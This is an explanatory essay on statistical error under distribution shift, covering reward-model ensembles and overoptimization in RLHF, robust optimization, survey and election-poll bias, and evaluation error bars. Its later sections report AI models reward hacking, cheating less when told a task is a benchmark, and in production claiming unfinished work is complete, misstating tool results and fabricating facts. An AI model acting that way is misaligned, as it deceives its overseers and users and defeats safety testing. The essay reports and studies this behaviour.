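Counts help little when almost every action is new, as with a language model's responses. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. The prompt is the state, the response is the action and the language model is the policy.

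Training pushes the language model toward responses unlike those that people compared, where the reward model is less reliable. Past some point, the predicted reward may keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. This is policy mismatch, and it can occur even if people's preferences never change. To detect unreliable predictions without counts, researchers train an ensemble of reward models and penalize responses for which the models' predictions differ.

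Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In place of human judges, a much larger reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the training comparisons, drawn from 46,000 prompts, and later scored the results. In some experiments they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

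Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the five scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. When the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and the ensemble picked one, all three improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, showed no overoptimization, but the mean showed some when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, which noticeably reduced performance.

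These results are good evidence that pessimism helps with policy mismatch, but they provide no evidence about environment change, because the same large model supplied the preferences for both training and the final test.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, obtained less favorable results with more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models and trained five reward models from each, varying the seed at both stages, for a total of 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

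The ensembles were more useful when their reward models had different pretraining. In a summarization task, the response chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's response 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining and 90% for five with different pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that no ensemble prevented, because all the members of an ensemble rewarded the same mistake. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the answers were. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest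 that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be high near the boundary between good and bad responses but too low far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

The algebra of shared errors is simple, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work it out. Suppose each of J models makes an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ belongs to model j alone, and all these parts are independent. Then

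variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the scores within the ensemble. The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. It cancels when we compare the models with one another, so they can agree closely while all being wrong. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover it. If every score for long answers is one point too high, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence of quality can separate the two cases.

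Afrin and Shihab audited real reward models and found that four models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. If all errors have equal variance, their average correlation is 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such models would reduce error only as much as 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because they used another learned model as the standard of quality, and random errors in that standard look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

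They then tested five models on school mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known. With 32 candidate solutions per problem, the five together chose a correct one about three percentage points more often than single models did. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement gave a correct solution on 10.8% of the 120 test problems, against 10.0% for the plain average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems by itself, so the test had little power to distinguish the rules. Still, the results give no sign that pessimism adds much to averaging.

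Searching over more candidates makes a shared error more harmful. For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab show that the search can inflate the winner's average score by up to √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the ensemble's error, where K is the number of candidates. This bound is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 candidates and 4.3 for 12,500. Averaging over more models reduces the standard deviation, but never below that of c.

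### Why a stronger penalty does not help

A developer might hope to cover shared errors by making the rule more pessimistic. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, provide a formula that shows why this fails. They derive a pessimistic reward from distributionally robust optimization, by letting an adversary replace the ensemble's distribution of scores r with a worse one and pay a cost for moving away from it:

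pessimistic reward = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)].

Here E is the average over the ensemble, and a smaller β means more caution. A very large β gives the mean, and β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with variance σ², the result is the mean minus σ²/(2β), so the formula includes all three rules that Coste and colleagues tested.

Adding the same error c to every score raises the pessimistic reward by exactly c for any β, because the factor exp(−c/β) comes out of the average. For example, a worthless response might receive scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 because all five models share an error of about one point, while a response truly worth 0.7 receives 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The worthless response has the higher mean (1.0 against 0.7) and an even larger lead on the lowest score (0.8 against 0.3). As with the well-documented action B, pessimism favors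 the option whose estimates look precise.

Hahami and colleagues stress that the pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution it is derived from. Small ensembles also limit the method, because a variance estimated from five members has a typical relative error of about 71% even if the members' errors are independent.

The lowest score is a useful bound when the errors in the scores are independent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest reward over an ensemble and treats each member's reward as an independent estimate of the true one. If five such estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all five are too high is 1 in 32. But if the people who compared the responses have different preferences from the eventual users, all five estimates center on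 the wrong preferences and can easily all be too high for the users.

### Robust training for changed preferences

Some recent methods do address changes in preferences, usually by modifying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) distinguish drift in users' preferences from a mismatch between the learned policy and the one that produced the data. They train against the worst distribution within a set distance of the preference data. In one experiment, they trained small models on preferences that mostly favored text expressing fear, then tested them on preferences that increasingly favored anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences but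 got worse as the two diverged, while the robust versions stayed stable.

On public benchmarks, one robustly trained version of an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 0.62 to 0.75 in instruction following but fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on a measure of multistep reasoning. Xu and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work.

They also set the radius by hand. To make the Wasserstein version practical, they replace the worst case with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the data. They justify this with a theorem for a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, as a radius for estimation error does. If the radius has to stay above zero as n grows, to cover a lasting change in preferences, the theorem no longer shows that the penalty matches the worst case.

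Other authors do not distinguish the two problems. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) says distribution shift is "also known as *overoptimization*", although its illustration shows a model being used by people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. A developer who treats the terms as equivalent could mistake a successful test against overoptimization, such as the one by Coste and colleagues, for evidence that a system will work well for new users.

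In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) divide the change in conditions more finely. Their ambiguity set has separate radii for the proportions of user groups, the prompts within each group, and which response people prefer given the prompt and the two candidates. The first two cover changes in the mix of cases, and the third covers conditional shift. For instance, a preference radius of 0.1 allows the share of people who prefer a given response to move by up to ten percentage points.

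Jian and Yang hold the candidate responses fixed in the set because they are fixed in the training data. The set therefore does not cover the policy mismatch that reward-model ensembles are meant to handle, though it does cover changes in users and preferences, which those ensembles omit. The protection also depends on the three radii being large enough for the set to contain the true distribution. Jian and Yang assume that it does, and their finite-sample theorem bounds only the error from estimating the robust solution with limited data.

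## Why does treating estimation error as shift give false assurance?

Jian and Yang give each kind of change its own radius. Most pessimistic rules have a single radius, set from the sample size, and people can easily take it as protection against shift too. A short argument shows why this is a mistake:

1. The error at deployment is the sampling error plus the shift.
2. A radius set from the sample size n limits only the sampling error.
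3. That radius shrinks toward zero as n grows.
4. The shift does not depend on n.

If the option does worse at the target than at the source, a lower bound computed from source data will fail at the target more and more often as those data accumulate. Its margin also narrows, which makes the bound look more precise.

The first step is Jeong and Rothenhäusler's split of the error, which is arithmetic and so holds for any average. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna, 2024) also keeps the two parts separate, analyzing an ambiguity set with one parameter for statistical error and another for corrupted or shifted data.

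Li and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the decision that had the lowest average loss in the log. Their bound on the extra loss at the target includes a term that is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between source and target and does not depend on n. They show with a small example that this term cannot be improved in general. A decision x between 0 and 1 has loss |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 at the source, so there is no sampling error and x = 1 has zero loss. If z is always 1.03 at the target, x = 1 has a loss of 0.03, which equals the distance between source and target, while x = 1/1.03 would have zero loss.

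The corresponding limit for a robust decision includes only the part of the distance outside the ball. If the radius is the margin from the running example and the drop is three points, 0.4 points lie outside the ball at 1,000 trials and 2.2 points at 10,000. The protection disappears as more trials shrink the radius.

### How fast coverage falls

Suppose the observed average is normally distributed around the source's true value with standard error σ/√n, and the target's true value is lower by a fixed drop Δ. The nominal 95% lower bound is the observed average minus 1.645σ/√n. It lies at or below the target's true value when

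observed average − source's true value ≤ 1.645σ/√n − Δ.

Dividing both sides by σ/√n turns the left side into a standard normal variable, so

coverage at the target = Φ(1.645 − Δ√n/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable is at most x. Without a drop, coverage is 95%. With any fixed drop, it falls toward zero as n grows.

The table applies this to the running example, with σ = 0.5 and a drop from 62% to 59%. The fourth column gives the highest confidence level at which the lower bound would still exceed 60%, if the observed rate is exactly 62%. In the last column, the observed rate varies by chance around a true source rate of 62%.

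| Trials | Margin (points) | Coverage of the 95% bound at the target | Confidence that the new option beats 60% | Chance that the rule adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 | 85% | 66% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 40% | 90% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 15% | 96% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | under 0.001% | 99.997% | 99% |

Coverage falls to 50% at about 750 trials, where the margin equals the drop. With 100 trials, the rule usually keeps the known option, which is the right choice at the target, but only because it has too little data to switch. With 10,000 trials, it almost always switches to the new option, which is worse at the target, because the evidence that this option is better at the source is overwhelming.

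Assuming that the rate is certain to drop makes for a harsh test, since conditions can also improve. Suppose the target's rate differs from the source's by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of three percentage points. The bound then holds about 78% of the time at 1,000 trials and 61% at 10,000. As trials increase, its coverage approaches 50% instead of zero, and an analyst would get the same 50% without subtracting any margin.

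Unfavorable shifts are also more likely among the options that a rule selects. An option can look good in the log because local conditions happened to suit it or because its sampling error was positive. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to shift too, and more trials under the same conditions don't remove the part caused by shift.

### When more data cost almost nothing

Surveys simulated with language models are an extreme case, because a researcher can generate as many responses as they like. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, consider a researcher who computes an ordinary confidence interval from simulated answers and uses it for the human population. In their illustration, the true average is 0.4 and the model's average is 0.6. With up to about six responses, the interval is too wide to be useful, and from about 18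 onward it excludes the true average. They also derive the two-sided version of the coverage formula, which shows that any gap between model and population lowers coverage below its nominal level at every sample size.

Huang and colleagues then tested eight models, released between 2022 and 2025, on 385 opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions. Generating more responses reduced only the simulation noise. They estimated that GPT-4o, the best model on the opinion questions, was worth about 58 human respondents, however many answers it produced.

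The same problem arises when analysts use a proxy for an outcome that is slow or expensive to measure. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, simulated domains in which the relation between proxy and outcome varied. A standard correction using labeled data from other domains improved coverage at first, but coverage fell as the sample in each domain grew.

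They also used a classifier's scores to estimate the share of toxic comments at 25 online publications. The resulting 95% intervals were on average half as wide as those based on the actual toxicity labels, and the two overlapped at only 64% of the publications. In a collection of controlled experiments where a model predicted the long-term outcome, the figure was 68%. Overlap is a lenient test, since an interval can miss the true value and still overlap another interval that contains it.

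### Can loose bounds absorb some shift?

Margins derived from concentration inequalities can be wider than sampling error requires, as Long and colleagues note. The extra width delays the loss of coverage under a shift but does not prevent it. Hoeffding's margin is about 1.5 times as wide as the normal one, and under a three-point drop it raises coverage at 1,000 trials from 40% to 71%. Its coverage then falls to 41% by 2,000 trials and to about 0.02% by 10,000. A margin that is c times as wide and still shrinks like 1/√n takes c² times as many trials to fall to the size of the drop.

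A wider margin delays adoption but does not make it safer. If the observed rate is 62%, the rule adopts the new option only once the margin is below two points, which is too small to cover a three-point drop. With a margin ten times as wide as normal, the rule would wait for about 170,000 trials, but the margin would still be below two points when it adopted the option. The slack in the bound depends on how the theorist proved it, not on how much conditions vary.

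### Does tuning on held-out data help?

Few practitioners use the theoretical radius. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) describes cross-validation as the most popular way to set it. The analyst divides the data at random into, say, five parts, tries several radii on four of them and scores the resulting decisions on the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has served as the test set, then keeps the radius with the best average score. This may look like a test of how the decisions would perform in deployment, because each one is scored on records that weren't used to make it.

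But random division removes shift from the test. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) points out that it artificially makes the records exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, so a held-out record is no more likely to be extreme than the others. If an analyst splits 10,000 trials from the running example into random halves, the two success rates will typically differ by about one percentage point, and with a million trials by about a tenth of a point, whatever the target's success rate is.

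Cauchois and colleagues calibrated prediction intervals on nine regression datasets to cover 95% of held-out cases. They then reweighted the test cases along the direction in which the inputs varied most, a plausible way for future inputs to change. Even slight reweighting often reduced coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

Tuning on source data also makes the radius shrink as the sample grows. In a simulated classification problem, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) compares the radius that cross-validation picks, the radius with the lowest test error, and the smallest radius whose bound holds in at least 95% of trials. All three shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of training records. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that predict quantiles. An analyst who replaces a formula with cross-validation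 sizes the radius better for sampling error but still makes no allowance for shift.

Validating on source data can even reduce coverage at the target. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), using source data to choose a setting of a regression model cut the coverage of its intervals under shift from 100% to 54% on one dataset, but raised it from 25% to 72% on another. A good score on source data is therefore weak evidence of coverage elsewhere. A more relevant test would hold out whole environments or later periods instead of random records.

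### Are larger datasets more diverse?

The fourth step of the argument holds when the extra trials come from the same environment, but it may fail when the number of environments grows along with n. A log of a million trials often comes from more places and periods than a log of a thousand, in which case the shift may shrink as n grows.

Suppose the new option's true success rate varies between clinics with a standard deviation, τ, of three points. If m clinics each contribute the same large number of trials, the logged average differs from the average over all clinics by about τ/√m, which is three points for one clinic and 0.6 for 25. More trials from the same clinics would not reduce this difference, but they would shrink a radius set from n.

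How much the extra clinics help also depends on the target. If every clinic will use the new option, the gap between log and target approaches zero as m grows. If one further clinic will use it, that clinic has its own deviation from the average, and the gap has a standard deviation of

τ√(1 + 1/m).

This is 4.2 points when the log covers one clinic and 3.1 when it covers 25, and it never falls below 3, however many clinics the log covers. The calculation assumes that the logged clinics and the new one are random draws from the same population, but data from 25 city clinics may predict poorly for a rural one.

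Having more environments also lets the analyst see how much conditions vary. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues estimated an allowance for shift from the differences between their simulated domains. With five domains, the basic version sometimes fell short under severe shift because the estimate was noisy. This was less of a problem with 25 domains.

### When is a shift small enough to ignore?

Whether real shifts are large enough to matter is an empirical question. The coverage formula gives a scale for answering it, the size of the shift divided by the standard error (Δ√n/σ). Jeong and Rothenhäusler distinguish three regimes, in which the shift is much smaller than the sampling error, comparable to it or much larger. A fixed shift passes through all three as the log grows, as the following figures for a half-point drop show.

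| Trials | Standard error (points) | Drop divided by standard error | Coverage of the 95% bound at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 10 | almost 0% |

When the shift is much smaller than the sampling error, the ordinary margin is good enough and more data from the source are worth having. When the two are comparable, the margin is too narrow, but widening it by a moderate factor restores coverage. Jeong and Rothenhäusler concentrate on this case, mainly for ease of exposition. Their theory assumes that the shift shrinks like 1/√n, which keeps it in proportion to the sampling error, but a real shift need not shrink as more data are logged.

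Once the shift is much larger than the sampling error, multiplying the normal margin by a fixed factor is not enough, because the factor needed grows with the sample size. To keep 95% coverage against a three-point drop, an analyst would have to multiply the margin by about 4.6 at 10,000 trials and by 37 at a million. Adding three points to the margin is simpler and has the same effect at every sample size. With a shift this large, more source data barely improve predictions of performance at the target. Going from 10,000 trials to a million reduces the typical combined error from sampling and shift from 3.04 points to 3.00.

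A decision can be right even when coverage is poor. After a half-point drop, the new option would still succeed 61.5% of the time, so adopting it would be right even though, with a million trials, the bound would almost never hold. Adopting it is a mistake only when the drop exceeds its true lead at the source, which is two points here.

A shift of size Δ equals the standard error when the sample size is (σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation of a single trial. For a success rate near one half, that is 250,000 trials for a shift of 0.1 percentage points, 2,500 for one point and about 280 for three points. An analyst with 10,000 trials can therefore ignore a shift of 0.1 points but not one of three points, and needs measurements of real shifts to know which is more likely.

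## How large are real shifts compared with sampling error?

Measuring a shift requires knowing the true value at the target, which is usually unknown. Sometimes an official count, an election result, a second test set or a log of real use lets us check an earlier estimate. We can then divide the actual error by the margin that the sample size implied. This section uses two-sided 95% margins, 1.96 standard errors either way, because pollsters and most researchers report those. If sampling were the only source of error, the ratio of error to margin would exceed 1 in 5% of cases and fall below 0.34 in half.

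### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

In the first half of 2021, several surveys asked US adults whether they had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the first doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three of these surveys with the CDC count. Delphi-Facebook recruited active Facebook users, and the Census Household Pulse contacted households by text message and email. Axios-Ipsos used a panel that the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by mail from a list of postal addresses. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panelists who had none at home.

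| Survey | Responses per wave | Margin (points) | Error in mid-May 2021 (points) | Error divided by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 0.8 | 14 | 18 |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 0.24 | 17 | about 70 |

These margins assume the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, so the true ratios are if anything higher. The margins also include the design effect, the factor by which unequal weighting of respondents increases the variance. It was about 4.6 for the Household Pulse and at most 1.5 for the other two.

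All three surveys overestimated uptake in May, and the largest survey had the largest error. The Axios-Ipsos intervals contained the official count in 10 of 11 waves, close to the expected 95%, so its ordinary margin of error was adequate for most of the period.

The CDC's count also had errors, because states reported some doses late. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming the count was off by 5% or 10%. If the count was 60%, a 10% error would explain only six of the 17 points.

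### How a small selection bias overwhelms a large sample

Bradley and colleagues explain these errors with an identity derived by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of the coauthors. Let N be the size of the population, n the number of respondents and σ the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. Let ρ be the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's outcome and whether the survey records that person's answer. Then

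observed average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

To prove the formula, let R equal 1 for people whose answers the survey records and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of R is n/N. The observed average is the population average of R × outcome, divided by n/N. Subtracting the population average of the outcome leaves the covariance of R and the outcome, divided by n/N. That covariance is ρ × σ × √((n/N)(1 − n/N)), and dividing by n/N gives the formula. The identity holds exactly for any sample, however people came to be in it.

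The United States had about 255 million adults, so with 250,000 respondents the square root is about 32. If 60% of adults had received a dose, σ is 0.49, and an error of 17 points requires a correlation of only 0.011. That correlation arises if 12.6 of every 10,000 vaccinated adults respond and 5.6 of every 10,000 unvaccinated adults do. A difference of only seven people in 10,000 is enough to make vaccinated adults 77% of the respondents.

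In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, which here is 0.00006. Dividing Meng's formula by the standard error of a simple random sample gives

error / standard error = ρ√N.

With a correlation ρ of 0.011, the error is about 175 standard errors, before any allowance for weighting. For a given ρ, the number of standard errors depends on the population size, not the sample size.

Inviting ten times as many Facebook users in the same way would have left the error near 17 points, because vaccinated people would still have been about 2.2 times as likely to respond.

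Bradley and colleagues also report an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same average squared error. It is roughly (σ/error)², the same expression that gave the sample size at which a shift equals the standard error. For Delphi-Facebook, it fell below 10 in April 2021.

Weighting by education could have corrected some of the Facebook survey's bias. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of the population but 21% of the weighted Facebook sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. This imbalance in education is a covariate shift. But the Household Pulse was weighted by education and race and was still off by 14 points. Most of its error must have come from differences between respondents and nonrespondents of the same education, race, age and sex, which weighting on those variables can't remove.

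Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March 2021 using only age and gender, the main variables available to the Facebook survey. The wave's error rose by one point, to about two, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 points in the same period.

### Vaccine surveys in India and Germany

Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official count. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two Indian surveys with official records from May to September 2021. The larger, with about 25,000 respondents in a typical sample, overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average. The smaller, with about 2,700, overestimated it by 14. Simple random samples of those sizes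 would have margins of error of 0.6 and 1.9 points, so the average errors were about 60 and 7 times the margins.

Researchers may have written about these surveys because they failed so badly. Von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, started instead from a systematic collection of 717 academic surveys conducted in Germany during the pandemic. She kept the 50 general-population surveys, from 18 research programs, that asked about vaccination and whose data she could obtain, and compared each with official vaccination records.

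| Age group | Surveys | Intervals that contained the official rate | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–59 | 34 | 5 (15%) | 9.8 |
| 60 and over | 50 | 13 (26%) | 6.2 |

Many of the surveys in each group are successive waves of the same program and probably share its faults, so they are not independent. Still, these figures make it hard to dismiss the American failures as flukes. Survey design made some difference. Among younger adults, surveys that drew a random sample and offered more than one way to respond had an average error of four points.

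Most surveys that began in the first months of the campaign underestimated uptake, and most later ones overestimated it. For younger adults, the median error was 2.6 points in the early surveys and 10.8 in the later ones. An allowance based on the error measured in spring 2021 would have been far too small that autumn.

### Election polls

Election results show the true level of support, so researchers can check polls against them. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections in the United States between 1998 and 2014. They used polls from the last three weeks of each campaign and measured the Republican share of two-party support. The root-mean-square error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most stated margins imply.

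The last column of this table gives the typical size of the error that remains after subtracting sampling error. For the Senate polls it is √(3.7² − 2.0²), and the other rows use the same formula.

| Office | Polls | Typical error (points) | Typical error from simple random sampling (points) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Remaining error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 3.1 |
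| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 3.3 |
| President | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.5 |

The typical error of a Senate poll was about as large as its 95% margin of error. Sampling error alone would have made it half that size.

Some of the remaining error is sampling error that pollsters left out of their calculations. Most pollsters report the margin of error for a simple random sample even though they weight their respondents. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that for some leading polls the weighting should raise the standard error by about 30%. That increase would account for all the error in the presidential polls but still leave about 2.6 points unexplained in the Senate polls.

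Shirani-Mehr and colleagues then fitted a model that separates excess error into a bias shared by every poll of the same election and extra variation from poll to poll. The shared bias averaged about two percentage points in absolute value. It probably arises because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. Late changes of mind are unlikely to explain it, since polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as those taken a week before.

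Averaging ten Senate polls reduces the sampling error from 2.0 points to about 0.6 but does not remove this bias, just as averaging reward models does not remove an error they share.

Over the whole period, the polls favored neither party, so a pollster could not have corrected the errors by subtracting a known bias. The errors in races for senator and governor were close to the case in the previous section where the shift varies at random around zero with a standard deviation of three points. The size of the bias can also change. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) extends the same model to the 2016 presidential election and finds considerably more bias than in earlier ones. It attributes a sizable part of the increase to the large number of undecided voters.

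### Image classifiers on new test sets

Surveys and polls depend on people's willingness to answer, but machine learning researchers can control how they collect a test set, so we might expect much smaller shifts in machine learning. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by rebuilding the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. They drew new images from the same sources, followed the original labeling instructions and tried to match the original mix of images. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

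Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a widely used network, fell from 78.3% on the original ImageNet images to 67.0% on the new ones. That drop is 28 times the margin of error on the original images, which was 0.4 points. The best CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a drop of about 12 times its margin of error.

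Sampling error in the new test sets is about one point, too small to explain drops of this size. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the particular images in the old test sets, because the most recent and most heavily tuned classifiers should then have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracy almost exactly by picking the easiest images from their pool.

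Some of that extra difficulty came from the way they rebuilt ImageNet. To match the old images, they used the share of human raters who agreed that an image showed its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that this share is measured with error. If the new pool contains more doubtful images than the original collection, a new image that 80% of raters accept is more likely than an old image with the same score to be a 70% image that got lucky ratings. The new image will therefore tend to be less clear. This is the optimizer's curse again, in the selection of images. The 11-point drop is real for a classifier tested on these images, but it probably overstates the drop that a faithful replication would produce.

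The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and ResNet-152 was 21st on both ImageNet test sets. Someone who used the old images to choose between two classifiers with clearly different scores would have made the right choice. But a developer who required at least 75% accuracy would have accepted ResNet-152, which fell below 75% on the new images. The running example is like the developer's case, because the rule compares the new option with a fixed 60%.

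### Error bars on tests of language models

Developers test language models with sets of questions or tasks called evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended reporting a standard error with each score and treating the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. On that assumption, a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a margin of 1.3 points.

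This margin can be too small even as a measure of sampling error. Many evaluations contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, and one misreading of the passage may make all the answers wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error on DROP was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he did not. Allowing for the grouping nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

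Miller's correction gives a proper margin for new questions from the same super-population, which is the source distribution. The target distribution, however, is what people ask the model to do in ordinary use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared model behavior in evaluations and in production (real use) at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which a model acting as an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable situations in production. The shift was therefore favorable, and a lower bound on the success rate from the evaluations would have been more cautious than it appeared.

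The gap was related to the models' assumptions about what the test measured. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. When they stated what the evaluation was measuring, performance changed substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the statement was correct. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

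Other tests suggest that a model can look safer in an evaluation than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

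Suppose an evaluator had run each model 1,000 times with the line included. The margin of sampling error would be 3.1 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.6 for Fable 5.2, so the gap would be about 1.3 times the margin for the first model and 17 times for the next. The post describes its results as very tentative. Because the runs were expensive, it reports tests of only the line that had looked most revealing in earlier work.

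To allow for this kind of shift, an analyst needs to know how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, but developers publish little about that. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Cheema objects that the report gives little or no information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

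### Predicted and observed rates in production

Developers can also make their tests more like real use and then check the tests' predictions after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with it.

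Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the production results. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds. The margins are approximate and assume that each forecast used about 200,000 conversations, the number they took from the preceding model's deployment.

| Misbehavior | Forecast | Margin | Observed | Error divided by margin |
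|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Misstating tool results | 198 | 20 | 207 | 0.4 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 281 | 23 | 259 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 8.4 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 127 | 16 | 322 | 12 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 1.8 | 35.2 | about 19 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The margin for this behavior is especially rough because the forecast is based on only about three cases.

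About half of the observed rates for all 20 kinds fall outside the margins calculated this way. Nearly all of those were higher than forecast, which is the dangerous direction when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The median ratio is about 1, three times what sampling error alone would produce. But several forecasts were so close that shift was negligible, and forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three model releases.

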